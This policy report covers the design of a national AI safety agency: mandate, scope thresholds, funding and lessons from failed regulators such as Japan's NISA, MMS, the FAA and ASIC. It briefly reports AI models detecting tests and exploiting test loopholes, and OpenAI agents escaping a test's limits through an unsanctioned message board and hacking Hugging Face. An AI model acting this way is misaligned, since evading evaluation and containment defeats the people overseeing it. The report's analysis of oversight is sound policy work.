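# Designing a National AI Safety Agency: Mandate, Powers, Funding, Technical Capacity and Accountability

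## What an AI safety agency is and what exists now

An AI safety agency is a public body that tries to keep the most capable AI models from causing serious harm. Some only test models and give advice, while others can order a company to do something and punish it if it refuses. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Agencies that can give companies orders and punish them are much rarer. The European Union has one, and on 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would create another.

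### What developers know and governments do not

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks, unlike a program built for one job. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more narrowly as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because nobody knows quite what a new model can do until somebody tests it, and a rule that covered only models already known to be dangerous would come too late.

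The companies that train these models, usually called developers, know which tests they ran and which they skipped, how well the safeguards held, and what their own staff use the models for. A government knows only what developers choose to publish and what outsiders discover after release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why governments know much less before release. Once a model is on public sale, regulators can learn about it without the company's cooperation, through user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' analysis. They have none of these sources for a model that only the company's own staff use, so they cannot find out for themselves that it exists or what it can do. A regulator may also need to know how much computing power went into training a model to show that the model falls under its authority, but it may have no right to demand that figure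 until it has shown this.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries help, although the developers still write them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes fuller disclosure, covering what the internal models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply and who is in charge of them.

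Even if developers disclosed everything they knew, some risks would remain unknown, because developers do not fully understand their own models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so even developers can miss a dangerous capability.

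### Five tasks and one imaginary release

Safety regulation in any industry consists of five tasks: setting rules, obtaining information, judging it, enforcing the rules and learning from accidents. Anderljung and colleagues proposed three "building blocks" for frontier AI (standards, visibility for regulators and compliance), which cover setting rules, obtaining information and enforcement. Judging information should be a separate task because an agency can make little use of test results if nobody there can interpret them. Learning from accidents should also be separate because the first rules for a new technology will be wrong in places.

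In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in June. A rule already in force requires it to test whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to have working safeguards unless the tests clearly rule this out. (Bengio and colleagues report that several real companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.) In April, the developer gives the agency its test results, a description of its safeguards and access to the model.

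The agency's scientists find two weaknesses in the tests. The volunteers who tried to get help from the model had only two hours each, and the model often detected that it was being tested. The scientists rerun the tests with more time and make them harder to recognise as tests, and the results are worse. The agency orders the developer to delay the release until it has strengthened the safeguards, and will fine it if it doesn't comply. The developer releases the model in August. In October a user finds a way around the safeguards, the developer reports it, and investigators trace the fault to an untested software update. The agency changes the rule to require developers to retest safeguards after every update.

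The scientists kept the April filing from going through, but without the power to hold the release, their second round of tests would have led to little more than a letter of concern.

In the story, the danger begins only with the release, but real AI systems can cause harm before then. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An agency that looked only at releases would have had no reason to notice. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, sent the government a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. The next month, in the Cabinet Office's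 *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to look at how companies might identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but they had not yet settled on a measure.

### Four kinds of body

Few public bodies do all five tasks, and the differences between them are mostly differences in which tasks they do.

| Kind of body | Sets rules | Obtains information | Judges it | Enforces | Learns from accidents |
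|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory institute | No, it advises | What developers agree to share | Yes | No | Through research |
| Regulator | Makes or applies them | Can demand it | Yes | Yes | Often, alongside other work |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Yes, for its members | Can demand it from members | Yes | Yes, against members | In part |
| Accident investigator | No, it recommends | Can demand it after an accident | Yes, to find causes | No | Yes, as its main job |

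The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an advisory institute that describes itself on its website as a directorate of a government department. It tests new models before release only because developers let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it "has no legal power to compel companies to share models". This dependence mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers. The stated aim was to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

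An institute without powers can still influence governments. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee what the UK AISI had concluded in a letter. Its staff believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. In response, Burnham wants an agreement among the G20 governments, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter did not bind any developer. Having no powers can also be an advantage, since a company may show more to a body that cannot fine it, but only while the company is willing to cooperate.

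The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the nearest thing to a working frontier AI regulator. It applies the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that breach them. Japan's system falls between adviser and regulator. Its AI Promotion Act lets the government request information and publicly name those who do not comply, but contains no fines, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Japan therefore has a statute but no full regulator, meaning a body that can make or apply binding rules and punish breaches.

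The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation funded by American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA is the obvious model for anyone who wants the AI industry to fund its own regulation.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships and trains. It can compel evidence, and it publishes causes and recommendations, but it does not assign blame or punish. A separate regulator makes the aviation rules. This separation lets pilots and engineers speak more freely, and it lets investigators criticise the regulator when it helped cause an accident.

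### Scoring an agency on paper

Whether a body is called an institute or a regulator is a poor guide to whether it can do its work. A scale that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026 is a better guide. They designed it to compare whole national AI policies on 25 criteria in five categories. The sixth criterion, institutional capacity, has four parts: whether a dedicated body exists, its independence and authority, its resources and expertise, and its coordination with other agencies. An evaluator scores each part from 1 to 5, choosing the highest level whose full description the official documents support. The two parts that matter most for designing an agency are described below.

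| Score | Independence and authority | Resources and expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No stated independence and no distinct legal authority over AI | No mention of either |
| 2 | Vague statements, with no guarantees and no specific powers | The need acknowledged, with no concrete commitment |
| 3 | Some measures for independence, but limited or unclear powers | Some resources, too few for the mandate, and a general reference to expertise |
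| 4 | Significant operational independence and defined powers, such as investigating, fining or setting standards | Dedicated funding or a significant budget, and a requirement for technical, legal and ethical experts |
| 5 | Independence guaranteed by statute or structure, with powers to make rules, investigate broadly and enforce directly | Substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding, with required senior experts and plans to recruit, keep and train them |

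Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored any country's full set of policies. On a plain reading, the UK AISI would sit at or near the bottom of the first column, because it is a directorate of a department and has no power to compel. It would do better in the second because of the technical staff it has attracted, so a strong score in one column does not imply a strong score in the other.

The first column scores independence and authority together, although an agency can have one without the other. A regulator might have heavy powers but a minister who decides when it may use them, and no level on the scale describes that body well. The paper's method was to split any item whose parts can differ in practice, so independence and authority should have been two items. Anyone using the scale to design an agency would do well to score them separately.

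The overall national score, meanwhile, barely registers any of this. Each category counts for a fifth of the total, this category has six criteria, and this criterion has four equally weighted parts, so independence and authority together carry

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120 of the total.

Raising an agency from the lowest level to the highest on that item moves the country's score by 4/120, or about 0.03 of a point on a five-point scale. A country whose regulator has no real power could easily tie with one whose regulator is powerful. Prabhakar and colleagues tell readers to start with the category results and the evidence notes rather than the total, but even the category is too coarse for questions about agencies. They also say that the scale measures what the documents provide, so a well-drafted law can score highly even if nobody enforces it, and an effective agency that works by informal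 practice can score badly.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries

People who design AI agencies borrow heavily from older safety regulators, especially those for nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states, but a newer group deals with domestic safety regulation and treats bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as possible blueprints. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show which nuclear policies will not work for AI.

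Much does carry over, starting with the usual reason for the comparison, which is that the worst accident in either field could harm a whole society. Both fields also require specialist knowledge, and several works in the review recommend deep technical expertise inside the regulator, not only in the firms it hires. Both have few operators, a similarity that Hatz does not list but that matters in practice. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, few enough for an agency to get to know each one well.

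The comparison with nuclear regulation is weakest on measurement. One work in the review recommends "affirmative safety" for AI, a principle of nuclear regulation under which the operator must demonstrate that a risk stays below a set limit. Nuclear engineers can estimate such risks, and the American benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is about one chance in ten thousand per reactor per year. AI models have no accepted figure of that kind, and Hatz reports that experts still disagree about the risks themselves. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". An AI agency could still put the burden of proof on the developer, but its staff would have to rely on judging the developer's argument, whereas a nuclear inspector can also check a calculation. A company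 could dispute that kind of judgement more easily in court.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, while the UK AISI's tests of hacking ability suggest that an AI advantage fades within months. In those tests, recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The small number of operators is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a capability that only a few companies have this year may be in a freely downloadable model next year. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has no direct nuclear parallel.

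National borders also make AI developers harder to inspect than nuclear plants. A nuclear plant is in the same country as its inspectors, but a model trained in California can serve users in Sydney without the developer having any site in Australia to inspect. An agency can therefore lose access to foreign models, as British testers did when they lost their early access for 17 days. A law compelling disclosure might not have helped much, because the developers would have faced a British order and a conflicting request from their own government.

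## How safety regulators have failed

Designers of AI agencies borrow from older safety regulators, several of which have failed badly. Four of those failures led to long official inquiries, which recorded what officials knew, what they did about it and what stopped them from doing more.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected Japan's nuclear plants. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials routinely moved between regulating the industry and promoting it.

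On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-eastern coast. The tsunami that followed flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident "manmade" in its July 2012 report. It found that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. Also in 2006, NISA told power companies to check their old plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO privately put off its final report on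 these checks until 2016, and NISA did not press for it.

The habit was older than NISA. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, another official body, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It decided that they did not need to, and asked the power companies to write the justification.

The parliamentary commission called all this regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It said this happened partly because the regulators knew less about the plants than the companies did, so they tended to accept the companies' view of what was necessary.

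Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA has five commissioners and comes under the environment ministry. Its staff face restrictions on moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, issued drilling permits and enforced the safety rules. The law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and also to protect people and the environment. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the later inquiry's view that MMS had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling from its creation in 1982.

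In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill published its recommendations in January 2011. It blamed the blowout itself on mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions at the well that had added risk and mentioned MMS approval for only one, the decision to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed. It mostly criticized MMS for its conduct in the years before the blowout.

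Under several administrations, MMS had tried to make companies run a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS had also wanted fuller accident data, but it gave up after companies complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed with them. As a result, companies had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which the commission took as a sign that companies were underreporting injuries.

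The commission thought that politicians' desire for lease revenue had pushed MMS towards quick approvals. MMS was also underfunded. Over twenty years, its budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stayed flat or fell while deepwater production boomed. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said that the regulators "were consistently outmatched" and lacked in-house expertise, according to KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011). During the spill, officials brought in more outside experts once they saw how limited MMS's scientific knowledge was, as Snow reported in *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*.

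Shortly after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon accident, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar renamed the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, and announced that he would split it into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. The presidential commission on the spill called this a significant improvement but did not think it would shield safety officials from pressure to increase production. It asked Congress to create an independent safety agency within the department, led by a technically qualified director with a term of five or six years, but Congress did not do so.

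### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new American airliner. It does not have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorise manufacturers' own employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the training material.

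In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down software, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a fault. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

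The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions.

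Delegation only partly explains the FAA's failure on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's employees did much of the checking, but after the first crash the FAA's own analysts estimated a high risk of further crashes, and their managers still let the planes fly.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 but still lets the FAA delegate some decisions to manufacturers' employees. The FAA must now approve each of these employees, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

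### ASIC, APRA and the Hayne Royal Commission

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices how financial companies treat customers, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) checks that banks, insurers and pension funds are financially sound. Both had the power to take companies to court well before the scandals of the 2010s.

For years, large banks and wealth managers charged customers, including some who had died, for financial advice they never received. By the end of 2022, six large institutions had paid or offered about A$4.7 billion in compensation for these fees and for bad advice.

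The government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to lead a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. In his September 2018 interim report, he wrote that ASIC "rarely went to court" to seek punishment for misconduct and that APRA never did. ASIC usually negotiated instead, and a company that had broken the law might agree to an enforceable undertaking, a written promise to put things right, often without admitting much. Hayne objected that this made breaking the law look like something to bargain over.

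Regulators have good reasons to negotiate. Court cases are slow and expensive, a regulator can lose them, and a settlement may get money back to customers years earlier. Hayne accepted that regulators would still negotiate sometimes, but in his final report of February 2019 he recommended that ASIC first ask whether a court should decide the consequences of a breach. He also recommended that ASIC separate its enforcement staff from the staff who deal with companies day to day, since people who meet a company every week may find it hard to sue that company. He left the division between ASIC and APRA in place and proposed a new body to review how well both work. The government created that body in 2021.

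### Four design faults

The inquiries blamed different things, and each fault has one case that illustrates it best.

| Design fault | Clearest case | How it did harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting purposes | MMS | Pressure for revenue and quick permits weakened safety rules | Separate safety from leasing and revenue |
| Dependence on the company's own checks | FAA | Officials did not understand a critical system that they certified | Approve the company's checkers individually and limit what they may decide |
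| Too little expertise | NISA | Officials deferred to companies that knew more than they did | Recruit, train and pay specialists |
| Reluctance to enforce | ASIC and APRA | Companies had little to fear from breaking the law | Consider court first, and separate enforcement staff |

Most of the regulators had more than one of these faults. NISA had all four, and MMS had at least three. This makes it hard to say how much damage any single fault did, and fixing only one can leave a regulator nearly as weak as before. For example, if MMS had been relieved of collecting revenue, it would still have had too few engineers to argue with BP.

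All four faults could easily appear in an AI agency. Developers know much more about their own models than such an agency does, so it starts out short of expertise and dependent on their checks. Whether its purposes conflict depends more on the choices governments make. The Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI) is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, much as NISA was part of the economy ministry. This placement matters less for a body that only advises than it would for one that could delay a model's release.

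### What failures alone cannot show

Researchers who study regulators because they failed will find faults in them, but they can't tell whether a fault is dangerous unless they also know how common it is among regulators that did not fail.

Suppose that a group of countries has 100 safety regulators, that four of them fail badly, and that three of the four had conflicting purposes. If 30 of the 100 had conflicting purposes, the failure rates are

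3/30 = 10% with the fault, and 1/70 = 1.4% without it.

If 75 of them had conflicting purposes, the rates are

3/75 = 4% with the fault, and 1/25 = 4% without it.

The inquiries into the four failures would read the same whether the fault made failure seven times as likely or had no effect on it.

Nobody has that full count, but two other cases help. Until 2004, Norway's Petroleum Directorate both managed the country's oil resources and regulated offshore safety, much as MMS did. Its worst disaster came in 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized and killed 123 people. Norway had no other offshore disaster on that scale in the 24 years before it moved safety to a separate body. Evidently, a regulator with conflicting purposes does not always fail. A regulator can also fail after its purposes are separated, as the FAA did. Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996,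 more than twenty years before the MAX crashes.

Delegation has a mixed record too. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft for decades while flying on American airlines became much safer. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) treats the Boeing 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings about mixing public and private regulation. It draws more hopeful lessons from the private certifiers of medical devices and the approved bodies that regulate British lawyers.

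They propose that governments license private regulators, set the results these must achieve, and require AI companies to buy their services. In a later version, *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments are unlikely to build the necessary technology themselves. (Clark worked at OpenAI when the first paper appeared and at Anthropic by the second.) Unlike Boeing's checkers, who were Boeing employees, a private regulator would not be employed by the developer. But the developer would still choose and pay it, as banks chose and paid the rating agencies. Much would depend on how readily the government revoked licences.

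Hindsight also distorts inquiries by making the important warning easy to pick out. An investigator who knows that a tsunami flooded the plant can search the files for the warning about tsunamis, but officials received it among many others, most of which came to nothing. This does little to excuse NISA, which knew of the danger for about five years and knew that TEPCO had not acted. It is a better excuse for regulators whose warnings were vaguer.

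The four cases are also one-sided, since all of these regulators were too lenient. Regulators can also do harm by being too strict or too slow, but that harm seldom leads to a public inquiry because it is hard to identify, as when patients never get a medicine that would have helped them. Japan's reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity before the Fukushima accident. All of them had stopped within 14 months, and only 15 have resumed operation since, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Some of that delay improved safety and some probably did not, but studying Fukushima alone would not show which.

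The inquiries can establish how a fault worked in a particular place. At the MMS, officials proposed a rule on accident data, companies objected to the cost, the budget office took their side, and near misses went unreported. That is good evidence that such a failure can happen, and good reason to guard against it, but it is little guide to how often it happens. The offshore commission itself worried about "fighting the last war", because reformers might repair the faults behind one disaster and miss those behind the next.

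### Whether the reforms worked

The US government created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to improve the collection of oil royalties, which the US Geological Survey had treated as a neglected side job. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that the new agency again gave too little attention to royalty collection and inspections. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan found that reformers' proposals before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill would have gone further in the same direction, streamlining the management of offshore oil and perhaps putting all of it in one agency. The prevailing advice reversed within months of the explosion, which is a reason for caution about how much it rested on evidence.

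The split has had disappointing results. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. Carrigan writes that political attention had turned back to encouraging exploration even before BP's well was capped.

The evidence from aviation is less direct. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in 2025 that weak FAA surveillance and audits had contributed. This suggests that the FAA was still too slow to notice when Boeing's own checks were not working. It does not prove that the 2020 law failed, because that law dealt mainly with the approval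 of designs and this was a manufacturing fault.

Australia's financial regulators did go to court more, but they soon lost cases, the risk that had made them reluctant to sue. APRA sued executives of the wealth manager IOOF and lost in 2019. That year ASIC also lost a large case against Westpac over the bank's lending, and it lost the appeal in 2020. In 2021 the government told ASIC to support the economic recovery, and ASIC stopped using its slogan "why not litigate?". A Senate committee concluded in 2024 that ASIC was still failing to investigate and enforce properly, and recommended splitting it in two. ASIC has won big cases since, and in September 2025 the bank ANZ agreed to pay A$240 million in penalties. The reform seems to have changed ASIC's habits, but unevenly and less than Hayne wanted.

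Japan made the most thorough reform of the four, and outsiders have reviewed it repeatedly. Experts from the IAEA (2016), the UN's nuclear agency, found that the new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had shown independence and transparency, but said it needed more competent staff and a better law on inspections. By 2020 the NRA had wider powers to enter plants, including without notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor restart, its first rejection under the stricter standards, as ABC News reported in *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards*. The government wanted more reactors running, so the refusal is fairly strong evidence that the NRA could act against the government's wishes.

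Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) was less good at noticing when a company deceived it. In 2014 and 2015 Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, applied to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where experts fear a huge earthquake. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. Chubu told the NRA that it calculated many possible seismic waves and used the average as its representative wave. From around 2018, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026), it deliberately chose a wave that differed from the average. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved the resulting estimate of 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

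An independent committee concluded in September 2026 that the falsification had begun by about 2012. World Nuclear News reports that staff felt pressured by senior managers over the slow restart, and that the managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations.

The affair barely harmed the NRA's reputation for independence. Three weeks after Chubu publicly admitted to irregularities, IAEA experts began another review in Japan, which ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). In March, Japanese ambassador Kaifu Atsushi told the IAEA's board that the experts had again found the regulator highly independent (*Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). The experts may well have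 been right, since Chubu could choose the numbers the NRA saw and so did not need to influence the regulator.

An AI developer could do much the same by running a safety test many times and filing only the most reassuring result. An agency could catch this if it had the results of every run and enough skilled staff to repeat some of them. The NRA instead caught Chubu through a whistleblower's tip. It investigated for months and suspended its review of the plant in December 2025, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). By then the review had lasted more than eleven years.

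## Mandate: what the agency is for and whom it covers

Japan and the United States rewrote their regulators' purposes only after accidents. A parliament that founds an AI agency can define the agency's purpose at the start. The founding law must also specify which models the agency covers, from what point it covers them, how far its rules apply abroad, and where other regulators take over. When a developer challenges an order in court, the judges will start with these provisions.

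### One purpose or several

Under the *Energy Act 2013*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has five purposes: nuclear safety, the health and safety of people on nuclear sites, security, safeguards (which keep civil nuclear material out of weapons) and the transport of radioactive material. Helping the industry grow is not one of them. The safety purpose is to protect people against "risks of harm from ionising radiations", and ONR must do "whatever it considers appropriate" for its purposes, which gives it wide discretion.

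The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA) works under a 1998 Act whose object is to protect people and the environment from "the harmful effects of radiation". Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) must treat air safety as "the most important consideration", but since 2019 it has also had to consider what its safety standards cost businesses and the community.

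The wording of the agency's statutory purpose matters most when somebody challenges a decision in court. Suppose an AI agency delays a release by eight weeks because the safeguards are weak, and the developer sues, arguing that the country will lose a data centre as a result. Australian courts interpret a statute in the light of its purpose. If the statute names only safety, the data centre is hardly relevant. If its wording is like that of the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's statute, officials could consider the loss of the data centre but could not put it ahead of safety. If the statute tells the agency to balance safety with investment, a court could send the decision back if officials had not considered the investment.

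There is a good case for mentioning innovation in the mandate, because officials who answer only for safety lose nothing from a delay and can always ask for one more test. CASA's wording handles this fairly well by letting officials choose the cheaper of two measures that protect people equally. A government department can keep the job of promoting AI. Separating promotion from safety guarantees little, as the FAA's record after 1996 showed, but it is easy to write into a new law.

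Australian ministers have so far mixed safety with investment promotion. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the Prime Minister's July 2026 announcement of national AI standards, industry minister Tim Ayres spoke of "securing critical AI investments here". The government also expects its planned safety duties to attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That prediction may well be right, but including investment in the agency's purposes clause would give a legal argument to every developer that threatened to leave.

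"Safety" needs limits too, because people use the word for everything from biased hiring software to biological weapons. An agency responsible for all of these would spend most of its time on complaints that other bodies already handle. Britain's parliament avoided this by tying the safety purpose of the Office for Nuclear Regulation to one source of harm, radiation from nuclear sites. An AI statute could likewise name serious harm from the capabilities or behaviour of frontier models. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concentrates on catastrophic and extinction-level risks. A purpose limited to those would be too narrow, because it would leave out incidents that do little damage but show that a developer has lost control of a model.

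### Which models the law covers

An agency can have a broad purpose but cover few organisations. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, has a purpose that extends to radiation in general, but it licenses only federal bodies, such as the operator of Sydney's research reactor. The states regulate private hospitals and mines. An AI statute therefore needs to define whom it covers as well as what the agency is for. The usual tests are the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of the company and what customers use the model for.

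Suppose that a company with 90 staff and annual revenue of US$60 million trains a model named Wattle and sells it as a programming assistant. Wattle has 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learns from 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the training takes about

6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

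The company then trains Wattle on programming problems, which takes another 4 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.12 × 10²⁵. Afterwards, Wattle can also break into computer systems about as well as a skilled professional.

| Test | Example of a rule | Does it cover Wattle? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | Only if the rule counts the practice stage |
| Capability | Can hack as well as a professional | Yes, once somebody has tested for it |
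| Company size | Revenue above US$500 million | No |
| Use | Hospitals, lending, hiring and similar settings | Not as a programming assistant |

A developer knows its revenue and planned compute before training starts, so officials can apply either test early and cheaply, but neither measures how dangerous a model is. California's SB 53 combines the two tests, placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than US$500 million in revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This spares small companies duties they would struggle to meet. It also leaves out Wattle, which meets neither test, although a criminal could do as much damage with it as with an equally capable model from a giant company.

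A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As developers learn to get more capability from each operation, dangerous models fall below it, and as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. It partly addresses the first problem by also letting the European Commission designate models below that threshold.

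Capability is the criterion closest to the law's purpose, but using it alone is circular, because the company has no duty to test Wattle until the law covers it. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring tests for any model above a fairly low compute threshold and using the results to decide whether the heavier duties apply. With a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, for instance, Wattle's developer would have to test it and would find the problem. ControlAI would instead require a licence to train models above 10²⁵ operations and ban certain capabilities at any size. As written, its ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would cover a great deal of everyday programming.

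A test based on use works well for harms that depend on the setting, such as a bad diagnosis, but it works poorly for Wattle because the people most likely to misuse it will not declare what they are doing. In 2024 the Australian industry department's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* combined the two approaches, and would have treated general-purpose models above some technical threshold as high-risk whatever their use. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, objected in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that this could capture common tools like ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. That is a fair complaint about a law meant for hospitals and employers, but those tools are the obvious place for a regulator of frontier AI to start.

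EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the Australian government defined frontier AI companies as developers of "the most technologically advanced models", without giving a numerical threshold. A relative definition like this keeps up with the technology, but a company can't tell whether the law covers it without knowing what its competitors have built. A model also stops being among the most advanced within a year or so, and would then fall outside the definition even though it can hack as well as before. The statute could prevent this by keeping a model covered once it has met the test, until the agency exempts it.

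### Training, internal use or release

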